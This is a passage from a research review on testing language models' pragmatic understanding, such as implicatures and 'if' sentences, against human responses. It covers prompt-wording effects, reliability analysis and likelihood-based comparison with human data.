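| Qwen2 7B | −0.29 | −2.25 | −2.23 | −1.21 | 0.00 | −1.91 | 0 |

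The same model can appear sensitive or insensitive to differences between word pairs, depending on the version of the comparison. Qwen2 7B treated all pairs alike in two versions, but its slope was −1.91 in the version that called it a helpful writing assistant. Cho concludes that pragmatic behaviour comes from an interaction between a model's probabilities and the task, and that neither direct measurement nor prompting alone is a reliable guide to competence.

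### What Cho's methods measure

Some of the disagreement between the methods probably comes from the design. The direct method compares two sentences that differ by the word "not". Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "The movie is good. The movie is", a model gives "excellent" a probability of 0.02 and "not" 0.04, and after "not" it gives "excellent" 0.01. The intended interpretation then has a probability of 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004. The other one is 50 times as probable, so the item counts as a failure.

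The extra word in the longer sentence lowers its probability, and "not excellent" may be an unusual phrase whatever comes before it. Suppose "excellent" is 200 times more probable than "not excellent" without "The movie is good" in front, and 50 times more probable with it. The first sentence has then shifted the probabilities in the direction expected of a reader who draws the implicature, yet the model still fails the item. Subtracting each sentence's log probability without the first sentence from its log probability with it would correct for this, as in the corrected string score.

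The comparison has the opposite flaw because the intended interpretation is always option 1, and Cho describes no reversed order. A model that always chose the label "1" would get a perfect score and a slope of exactly zero regardless of the sentences. Qwen2's zeros fit that explanation, though the models might also have chosen the sentence with "not" every time because they applied the implicature to every pair. Swapping the options on half of the items would separate these explanations, since a preference for "1" would lower the score on the swapped items to near zero.

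The slopes are hard to interpret because Cho says that the order reflects the pairs' tendency to trigger the implicature, but not whether that tendency comes from human answers or from each model's own. None of the slopes is positive. Sorting the pairs by each model's own accuracy would guarantee this, whereas if the order came from people, a model whose answers were unrelated to theirs should sometimes produce a positive slope by chance.

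The size of the slopes also suggests that the order of the word pairs came from the models. If the slopes are in percentage points per word pair, as seems likely, the steepest possible slope over 60 pairs is −2.5, which requires 100% accuracy on the first 30 pairs and 0% on the rest. A smooth decline from 100% to 0% gives about −1.7. Flan-T5 Large's slope of −2.37 is therefore close to that of a sudden drop. If the order came from people, the model would have to agree with them almost perfectly about which pairs belong in which half, which seems unlikely for such a small model. If the order did come from the models, a steep slope shows only that a model treats word pairs differently, not that it does so as people do.

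The phrase "can you conclude" may also invite a logical reading. It doesn't strictly follow from "The movie is good" that the movie isn't excellent, so a careful reader could answer "no". Flan-T5's training also included many tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, which could strengthen that reading. The verb alone probably doesn't explain the model's answers, because Cho took the question from the human experiment, and people still draw many implicatures when asked what they would conclude.

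The lack of a speaker in Cho's prompts may matter more. The prompts are about the relation between two sentences, but a scalar implicature depends on somebody choosing the weaker word. In Aparicio and Ronai's experiment on "smart" and "brilliant", people read a remark by Mary and said what they would conclude Mary thinks. A fairer prompt might be, "Mary says that the movie is good. Does she think it is excellent?"

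In the comparison, neither "excellent" nor "not excellent" follows logically from "good", so a strictly logical reader has no correct option. High accuracy on it doesn't show that the models avoided the logical reading.

In Cho's results, six small, now outdated models scored very differently depending on the method. This difference doesn't show that the models had no stable ability, because the direct method works against the intended interpretation and the comparison method may favour it.

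### Prompts that suggest how to reason

Some prompts change more than the wording. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) tested whether advice based on pragmatic theory makes models' judgements more like people's. The materials came from an experiment by Stephanie Solt, Mühlenbernd and Mariya Burbelko, in which 371 people rated speakers who gave exact or approximate numbers. In one scenario, Jamie tells either an insurance agent or a friend that Jamie's stolen bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". People rated exact speakers as more competent, especially when exactness mattered, as with the insurance agent. The experiment found ten significant effects of this kind.

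Mühlenbernd gave the same ratings task to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with four prompts. One used the original instructions. Another added a worked example in which someone gives an approximate time instead of an exact one. A third added an instruction to consider what the speaker might know and want, and a fourth included both additions.

All three models got the direction of all ten effects right with every prompt. To compare sizes, Mühlenbernd divided each model's effect by the human one. If people rate the exact speaker 1 point more competent and a model's difference is 2.5 points, the ratio is 2.5. The calibration deviation is the average distance of these ratios from 1:

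deviation = (1/10) × Σ |ratioᵢ − 1|

| Model | Original instructions | Worked example | Knowledge and motives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.48 | 2.09 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

The prompt wording therefore changed the strength of a social inference but not its direction. Any of the prompts could be used to test whether models think "about $500" sounds less competent to an insurance agent, but how much less depended on the prompt. The worked example made Claude and Gemini exaggerate more, while thinking about knowledge and motives made them exaggerate less.

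Mühlenbernd takes this improvement as a sign that models benefit from explicit reasoning about speakers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt also asks for "a balanced social evaluation", which could push ratings towards the middle of the scale. That would help Claude and Gemini, which exaggerated the effects, but do little for GPT-4o-mini, whose effects were already close to the human ones or too small. The prompt also tells the model to list possible reasons and then reply with only a single number, so a model without a separate reasoning stage can't write the list. A control prompt that asked only for a balanced rating would test the simpler explanation.

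These prompts are not equivalent wordings, so the results don't directly support the first premise. They do show that some findings can hold under large changes to the prompt while others don't.

### One model at 80 and 50, another at 65 and 65

Suppose two models answer 100 pragmatic items with two wordings that experts consider equivalent. The numbers are invented.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
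|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Model B | 65 | 65 | 65 |

A researcher who used only the first wording would report that A is 15 points better than B, and one who used only the second would report the reverse. The two models have the same average, but it doesn't mean the same thing for both. If the items have two options, A's 50% on the second wording is chance level, and A may not have understood what that wording asked. Its ability would then be closer to 80%. If the first wording gives away the answer, its ability would be closer to 50%. The average is accurate only if the two effects cancel out.

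B may have gotten different items right with each wording, even though its equal scores make it look more trustworthy. It got 65 of the 100 items right each time, so the two sets could have anywhere between 30 and 65 items in common. If B had an ability that worked equally well with either wording, the overlap should be close to 65. If its successes with one wording were independent of its successes with the other, the expected overlap would be only about 42 (0.65 × 0.65 × 100). The researcher needs to compare the items as well as the totals.

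The number of items matters too. On a 20-item task, the gap between a model scoring 80% with one prompt wording and 50% with another is only just significant, even if no item changes in the other direction. If the model gets seven items right only with the first wording and one only with the second, the gap is the same but the p-value rises to 7%.

### Separating a general shift from a changed pattern

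With several wordings, several models and many items, a researcher can split the variation in scores into parts. Kishore's tutorial explains how to do this with generalizability theory, which language testers have long used to separate differences between learners from differences between examiners and tasks. Applied to pragmatic items, the model's score on an item is the overall average plus these effects:

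| Effect | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models do better whatever the wording |
| Item | Some items are easier for every model |
| Wording | One wording is easier for every model |
| Model × item | Models find different items hard |
| Model × wording | A wording helps some models more than others |
| Item × wording | A wording changes which items are hard, in the same way for all models |
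| Model × item × wording | A wording changes which items a particular model gets right (this also includes random variation, if each question is asked once) |

The effect of wording alone shifts every model's score by the same amount. If A scored 80 with the first wording and 50 with the second, while B scored 70 and 40, both would score 30 points lower with the second wording and A would be ahead either way. In the table of A's and B's scores, the first wording is better by 15 points on average, but A scores 30 points higher with it and B scores the same, so the model × wording effect reverses their ranking.

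More items don't reduce this effect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows it for benchmarks that use a language model as the judge, where extra questions can't remove a judge's preference for particular systems. The same reasoning applies to wordings. The reliability of a comparison between models is the share of variance that comes from real differences between them:

reliability = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × item)/n + σ²(model × wording)/w + σ²(all three)/(n × w)]

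Here n is the number of items and w is the number of wordings. For example, the four variances might be 100, 1,500, 36 and 500 squared percentage points.

| Design | Answers per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one wording | 100 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 items, one wording | 1,000 | 0.72 |
| 100 items, four wordings | 400 | 0.80 |

Even with infinitely many items, one wording could not get past 0.74. Asking the same question repeatedly is also a poor use of money. In Kishore's simulated example, five runs with one model and one wording raised reliability from 0.74 to only 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, which would have looked reassuring despite the lower reliability.

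Unlike studies that find a large effect of prompts, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) concluded that prompts and their interaction with the model explained little of the variance. It compared a basic prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitated a search for background information.

Two or three prompt wordings are too few to estimate well how much wording affects results. In Kishore's simulation with four wordings, the estimated wording variance was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how unusual models' invented creatures are, used six and checked whether each pair of wordings ranked the models in the same order.

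Different wordings can agree and still measure the wrong thing. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated ratings, and the reliability figures didn't reveal it. If every version of Cho's comparison puts the intended answer first, averaging them won't remove a model's preference for "1". Rewording a question also doesn't change the kind of task. According to *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), many models were much better at judging whether language was pragmatically appropriate than at producing such language.

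### People are sensitive to wording too

One objection is that people would also fail this standard. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students who had read little background information chose a safe option 19 points more often when the text described its outcome as lives saved rather than lives lost. The outcomes were the same, but nobody would say that the students couldn't understand the choice.

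People's answers about implicatures also depend on the question. In *What the inference task can tell us about the comprehension of scalars*, Sun and Breheny asked 40 people about sentences such as "Some of the students passed". One block of trials asked whether they would conclude that not all the students passed, and another asked whether the speaker could think that all of them did. "Yes" to the first question and "no" to the second both count as implicatures. The first question produced slightly more implicatures for "possible" (p = 0.059), and "some" showed a similar tendency. The second produced significantly more for number words such as "three", which people may understand as "exactly three" or "at least three". The question therefore changed the pattern across words as well as the overall rates.

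The objection is right that varying scores don't rule out an ability, since people's scores also vary with wording and nobody would deny that they can understand "some". But a single wording still isn't adequate, because human norms are also specific to the wording used to collect them.

Models also vary in places where people don't. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models, now outdated, on changes to survey questions whose effects on people are well known. The models mostly failed to show the human effects, and they reacted to other changes that made no significant difference to people. Subasic and colleagues gave their paraphrased grading instructions to ten experienced annotators as well as to models. Agreement among the people was 0.80 across the wordings, at least twice as high as among the models, even though people's ratings could also differ for reasons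 unrelated to wording. Models may be steadier, though, at working out what a speaker means, which is a different task from grading a text.

Steady answers across wordings don't make a model humanlike either. The study of lives saved and lost mentions a finding that reasoning models hardly react to such framing, so they can be more consistent than people. For pragmatic items, the useful comparison is whether the same wording changes affect people and models on the same items. If "could the movie be excellent?" changes both groups' answers about "good" but not about "some", the question has probably changed the task for everyone. If it changes only the model's answers, the problem is more likely to be how the model interprets the question.

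## Comparing models with people

To find out whether a rewording affects models as it affects people, a researcher first has to decide what counts as behaving like people. Studies in this field use four standards:

- the answer key: how often the model picks the option that the test's authors marked as right
- the average human score: whether the model gets as many items right as people do
- the spread of human answers: whether the model's answers vary where people disagree
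- the item-by-item pattern: whether the model finds the same items easy and hard

A model can meet one standard and fail another. The invented figures below show how often people and three models choose the intended answer on four two-option items. The last column gives the chance that two people, or two runs of the same model, choose the same answer to an item.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average | Two answers agree |
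|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 90% | 60% | 55% | 75% | 69% |
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Model C | 55% | 60% | 90% | 95% | 75% | 69% |

A model can score higher than people on the answer key and so fail to match their average, as Gemini-3.5-Flash did when it chose the scripted television punchlines more often than native speakers did. Another can match the human average but give the same answers every time, always missing an item that most people get right. A third can match both the human average and the human spread but struggle with the items that people find easy.

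Someone building an assistant would probably want Model A, which always catches the hint. The other standards matter more for a model meant to stand in for participants or to help explain how people interpret remarks. *HLB* (Duan, Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of this approach. It scored 20 models by how closely the distribution of their responses in ten psycholinguistic experiments matched that of over 2,000 people.

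### Fit to human data as a likelihood

Researchers can test the average, the spread and the item pattern together by treating a model's probabilities as a prediction of how people will choose. The likelihood is the probability of the actual human answers if that prediction were right. If nₖₗ people chose option l of item k, and the model gives that option the probability pₖₗ, then

log-likelihood = Σₖ Σₗ nₖₗ × log pₖₗ

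plus a term that is the same for every model. Suppose 15 of 20 people choose the intended reading of a remark and five choose the literal one. A model that predicts 75% and 25% gets −11.2, and a model that predicts 99% and 1% gets −23.2. The human answers are about 150,000 times more probable under the first model, although the second would do better on the answer key.

If a model gives a probability of zero to an answer that even one person chose, the likelihood of the whole dataset under that model is zero. Researchers therefore often assume that people guess at random in a small share of trials, ε, and replace each model probability p with (1 − ε)p + ε/k, where k is the number of options.

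Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, used this approach on a word game, with models that are now long out of date. Their 302 participants read descriptions of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. As listeners, they saw the word "blue" and picked the object the speaker probably meant. The blue square is the pragmatic choice, because a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle". As speakers, they picked a word for one of the objects. The game had 100 versions, with different colours, shapes, textures and orders.

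The researchers took the average log probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each option and converted these scores into predicted choices:

P(option) ∝ exp(α × score)

With α at zero, all options are equally likely. With a very large α, the top option gets all the probability, as ordinary accuracy scoring assumes. They fitted α and ε to the human answers, used the fitted model to generate artificial answers, and checked whether these resembled the real ones.

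On individual items, the model failed this check for both speakers and listeners. On some versions, GPT-3.5 clearly preferred an option other than the pragmatic one, a preference people did not show. The fitted α was only about 0.5 for speakers and 0.7 for listeners, so fitting flattened the model's preferences considerably.

Franke and colleagues then pooled all the versions and tried to predict only the overall share of each kind of answer in each role (a condition-level prediction). They averaged the scores, averaged the probabilities, or counted how often each kind of option came top. All three methods worked for speakers, but only counting worked for listeners. Counting assumes that the model always picks its top option, which the item-level data had already ruled out, so they call the model "right for the wrong reasons". It resembles Model B, which fails one item completely but happens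 to match the average for people, who disagree on several items. They also tested six versions of Llama 2, and none fitted the item-level data.

The item-level test had only about six human answers per version in each role. A simple theory of cooperative speakers, which makes the same prediction for every version, passed the check at both levels. This suggests that people responded similarly to all the versions, and that GPT-3.5 predicted differences that weren't there.

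In a follow-up, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, report accuracy and likelihood side by side. They compared a plain prompt with a program that takes a language model through Grice's reasoning in steps:

1. Check which expectations about a cooperative speaker the remark violates.
2. Pick the most plausible violation.
3. Propose four interpretations that would explain it.
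4. Match each interpretation to an answer option and take the majority.

The materials were 120 new utterances, answered by 285 people, and the 20 maxims items from the MIT battery. Overall, the program was more accurate than the plain prompt and assigned higher probability to people's answers, though with GPT-4o the two fit those answers about equally well. But the program also beat the plain prompt when it skipped the first two steps. In the full version, a GPT-3.5 model flagged almost every expectation as violated, while people flagged far fewer. A better fit to people's answers is therefore weak evidence that the program reasons as they do.

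A model's answers may change reliably from item to item without following the human pattern. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) tested seven models on a game in which the player hints at two hidden objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, by choosing from a fixed list of sizes. "About the size of a football" describes the pair best, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the pool. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits the pair less well but helps a listener more, because it fits only 231 objects. Huynh scored each model under three rules. The choices depended on the item in all 21 combinations of model and rule, but in eight of them Huynh could not distinguish the model's strategy from random picking. Huynh has not yet collected human data for this game, so it is still unknown which hint people would choose.

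### Twenty runs of one model

Models differ most clearly from people in the spread of their answers. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, studied sentences about what somebody can do, with "even" or "only" added. "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is not a great cook, and "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is unusually good.

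In the experiment, 108 people rated the ability of the person described in a sentence from 1 to 5. Each participant saw one of four layouts of the scale, horizontal or vertical and in normal or reversed order. Llama 3.3 70B rated all 60 sentences in all four layouts, 20 times each, for a total of 4,800 ratings.

| | "Even" | "Only" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.07 | 4.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.41 | 5.00 |

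The model got the direction of the difference right in every layout but exaggerated its size by more than half. All 2,400 of its ratings of the "only" sentences were 5, and its ratings of the "even" sentences varied much less than people's.

The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 1. They also tried settings from 0 to 2 on a subset of the sentences, and the answers remained highly stable. Temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if a model gives "5" a probability of 0.9999 and "4" a probability of 0.0001 (invented figures), a temperature of 2 raises the chance of a "4" to only about 1%.

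That study tested one model from 2024, but newer models behave similarly. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and models how likely one event was to follow from another, such as heavier traffic after an accident on the highway. They collected 25 to 30 human ratings for each of 210 items and sampled eight reasoning models 30 times per item. The models' answers almost never varied as much as people's, and they tended to avoid the middle of the scale, where people disagreed most.

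A model's answers can vary as much as a group's without reproducing the differences between individuals. Suppose half of a group always takes "some" to mean "not all" and the other half never does, while a model gives each reading half the time. On any single item, both give the "not all" reading 50% of the time. Across two items, each person gives the same reading twice, but the model's two answers match only half the time. Differences between people often persist across items. Franke and colleagues cite earlier research in which some participants consistently behaved like literal listeners and others like more sophisticated ones. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) builds on a finding that people with higher scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns, draw one kind of pragmatic inference more often.

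Variation between runs, by contrast, comes from random draws from one fixed set of probabilities. More runs give a more precise estimate of those probabilities and no information about how other models or people would answer. In survey statistics, m answers from the same source are worth about

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between answers from that source. With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.9, the result is 1.1. The 20 runs are useful for a claim about Llama 3.3 70B with this prompt, but for a claim about language models in general they count as roughly one participant.

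Some researchers try to add the missing variety by giving a model short descriptions of many different people and having it answer as each one. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared how much GPT-5-mini's answers varied between runs with the same description and how much answers varied among real people who fitted that description. The model's variance was 12% of the human variance, ranging from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for loyalty towards leaders. These were survey questions, and pragmatic items might give different figures.

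### Each model as one participant

Researchers can treat each model, rather than each run, as a participant. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, which tested 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They divided the items in each language into three lists of 27. Each person answered one list, and each model answered all three. At least 25 people answered each list, to match the number of models.

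The items tested two kinds of "if" sentence. In the first, Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", the lawn is not mowed, and the question is whether Paul got the money. Most people infer that he didn't. In the second, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and John is not hungry. The expected answer is that there is pizza, since John's appetite doesn't affect what is in the oven. Neither answer strictly follows in standard logic, where an "if" sentence with a false first half is true whether or not the second half is true.

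| | Expected answer, lawn type | Expected answer, pizza type |
|---|---|---|
| People | Over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Models matched people on control items whose answer was in the story, but did much worse on items that needed an inference. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to the logical meaning of "if" and missed both inferences. Eight, including Llama 3.3 70B, read every "if" as "only if", which gives the right answer about the lawn and the wrong one about the pizza. Falcon 7B tended to answer yes to every question.

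Treating each model as one participant lets the statistical analysis account for the large differences between models, and it prevents a model that is run thousands of times from dominating the result. But human participants are separate individuals sampled from a population, whereas the researchers chose the 25 models, so the average depends on their choices. The list includes three Claude models and four from OpenAI, and models within each family probably share much of their training. It also includes a small question-answering version of BERT, an older kind of model, which got none of the critical items right.

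An average over models can also describe none of them. If 12 models always fail the lawn items and eight always pass, the average is 40%, but no single model scores 40%. The same could be true of people, whose 57% on the pizza items might mean that each person expects pizza only some of the time, or that a little over half always expect it. Each person answered only three critical items of each kind, which is too few to tell.

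The averages do show that many people distinguished the two kinds of sentence. Someone who gives the same answer to every critical item can be right about only one kind, so their two scores add up to at most 100%. The human averages add up to more than 145%. Llama's scores add up to 114%, so it distinguished the two kinds at most slightly. The problems with the averages therefore don't undermine the conclusion that these models apply one reading where people adapt theirs.

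The models may have given logical answers partly because the question began "Based on what Mary says, is it true that", which, like Cho's "can you conclude", may encourage a strict reading. Morosi and colleagues tested the models in October and November 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

### Who the people are

These studies measure human performance on a sample of people, and the size of that sample affects what a researcher can detect. If 70% of people choose the intended answer to an item, the standard error of that figure is about 8 percentage points with 30 participants and 14 with ten, the number of native speakers per language in PILAPS. Noise in the human figures also lowers item-by-item correlations between models and people, including those that Hu and colleagues report. If 60% of the variation in the measured human scores reflects real differences between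 items, even a model that predicted those differences perfectly would correlate with the scores at only √0.6, or about 0.77.

To judge how well a model fits human data, researchers need to know how well other people's responses would fit the same data. Wu and colleagues split their participants into two groups and compared the groups' averages on text experiments, which gave an R² of 0.93. The best of their 50 models reached 0.59. The 0.93 is probably a little high as a target, because both groups took part in the same study. Kamath and colleagues had 30 new people rate 30 of their items, and the new and old averages had a rank correlation of 0.98. Another group, given slightly different instructions, reached 0.97.

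Participants' culture and background also affect the comparison. Kamath and colleagues recruited native English speakers in Britain, the United States and Canada, and the 285 people in the experiment on Grice's reasoning were all in the United States. A model that differs from these groups might be closer to speakers elsewhere. Comparisons between languages can also reflect other differences, such as age. In the study of "if" sentences, the English speakers averaged about 46 years old and the Catalan speakers about 34.

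Morosi and colleagues recruited 364 people and excluded 51, either for getting too many filler questions wrong or for reporting a language disorder, speech therapy or neurodivergence. Excluding careless participants is sensible, but the other exclusions narrow the range of human interpretation that the baseline represents. The researchers excluded no models, even though Falcon 7B tended to answer "yes" and four of the nine filler questions called for a "no". A person who answered the same way might well have been excluded.

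Inattention is a particular problem in short online tasks. Franke and colleagues' participants chose objects that didn't fit the word, such as a green square for "blue", surprisingly often. The fitted value of ε suggests that they guessed randomly on 12% to 14% of trials, whereas people in an earlier version with pictures almost never chose objects that didn't fit. The researchers had replaced the pictures with text so that people and models would see the same thing, which may have made the game harder for people. Some participants may also have rushed, because the payment for the whole session covered less than two minutes at the advertised rate.

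A model that matched these data perfectly would sometimes pick a green square for "blue". Matching such lapses is useful for predicting what online participants will do, but for studying pragmatic inference it is better to model them separately, with ε, or to screen for them. Kamath and colleagues gave people five practice items with feedback and excluded anyone who failed more than one of five attention checks.

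### From understanding to use

All these comparisons test the model as a listener or judge. People also use their pragmatic understanding as speakers, and *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* tests whether a model's success in one role predicts its success in the other. The researchers gave 14 models the same items in both roles across three tasks, though only three of the models took the first task.

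| Task | As speaker | As listener |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded questions (German) | Answer a political question that rests on a false assumption | Label whether an answer accepted or rejected the assumption |
| Word choice (German) | Fill a gap with one of two words, such as "the" or "a" | Judge whether the completed sentence is appropriate |
| Deduction (English) | Supply the missing word in a conclusion | Judge whether the conclusion follows |

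The word-choice task relies on people's preference for the more specific word when it fits, which is why they say "the sun" and not "a sun". These are some of the accuracy scores, and those for loaded questions come from the harder of two sets.

| | Loaded questions: speaker | Listener | Word choice: speaker | Listener | Deduction: speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 38% | 60% | 96% | 48% | 56% |
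| GPT-4o | 38% | 63% | 67% | 92% | 50% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 100% | 82% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Many models, especially the smaller open ones, did better as listeners. The two newest models showed the opposite pattern on word choice. Claude scored 5% on deduction mostly because of how it formatted its replies, since the researchers' program could read only about one in twenty of them as an answer.

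Some of the listeners' advantage comes from the design. On loaded questions, listeners choose among three labels, so Mistral-7B's 38% is barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Speakers have no comparable chance baseline. The listener's prompt also states the false assumption, which the speaker has to notice unaided. The question "What might she be trying to convey?" helps readers of the Nate item in the same way.

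The researchers then compared the roles item by item. On word choice, GPT-4o filled the gap correctly for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and for all of the few it had misjudged, so recognising the right word evidently didn't help it produce that word. On the loaded questions, the link looked strong, since GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 61% of the cases it judged correctly and only 5% of the others.

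That link may be misleading. If GPT-4o was judging its own answers, as the design suggests, these figures imply that it correctly labelled about 95% of the answers in which it had rejected the assumption, but only about 41% of those in which it had accepted it. A judge that tends to choose "rejected" would produce this pattern even if understanding and use were unconnected.

Pan and Kehler, in *Do Large Language Models Recognize and Utilize Non-Mandated Pragmatic Enrichments?*, tested whether models recognise implied reasons and use them during reading. "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" suggests, without saying so, that she detests them because they are rude. GPT-4 and GPT-4o recognised this when asked, and almost never reported a reason where the sentence suggested none. For smaller open models, the researchers added "and I don't know why" to the sentence, which should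 be a less likely ending if the reason is already clear. The Llama models, but not GPT-2, gave this ending a lower probability when the sentence suggested a reason.

The next experiment tested whether models use the inference to decide what a phrase refers to. People are more likely to expect "who" to describe the children in "Melissa detests the children of the musician who" than in "Melissa babysits the children of the musician who", because they expect a reason for her dislike. Pan and Kehler conclude that larger and more recent models show this ability to some degree.

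None of this shows that people are more consistent than models as listeners and speakers. Children generally understand words before they can say them, and adults can find a reply odd without being able to think of a better one. The listener and speaker study tested no people, so people might also show a weak link between judging and producing the same item.
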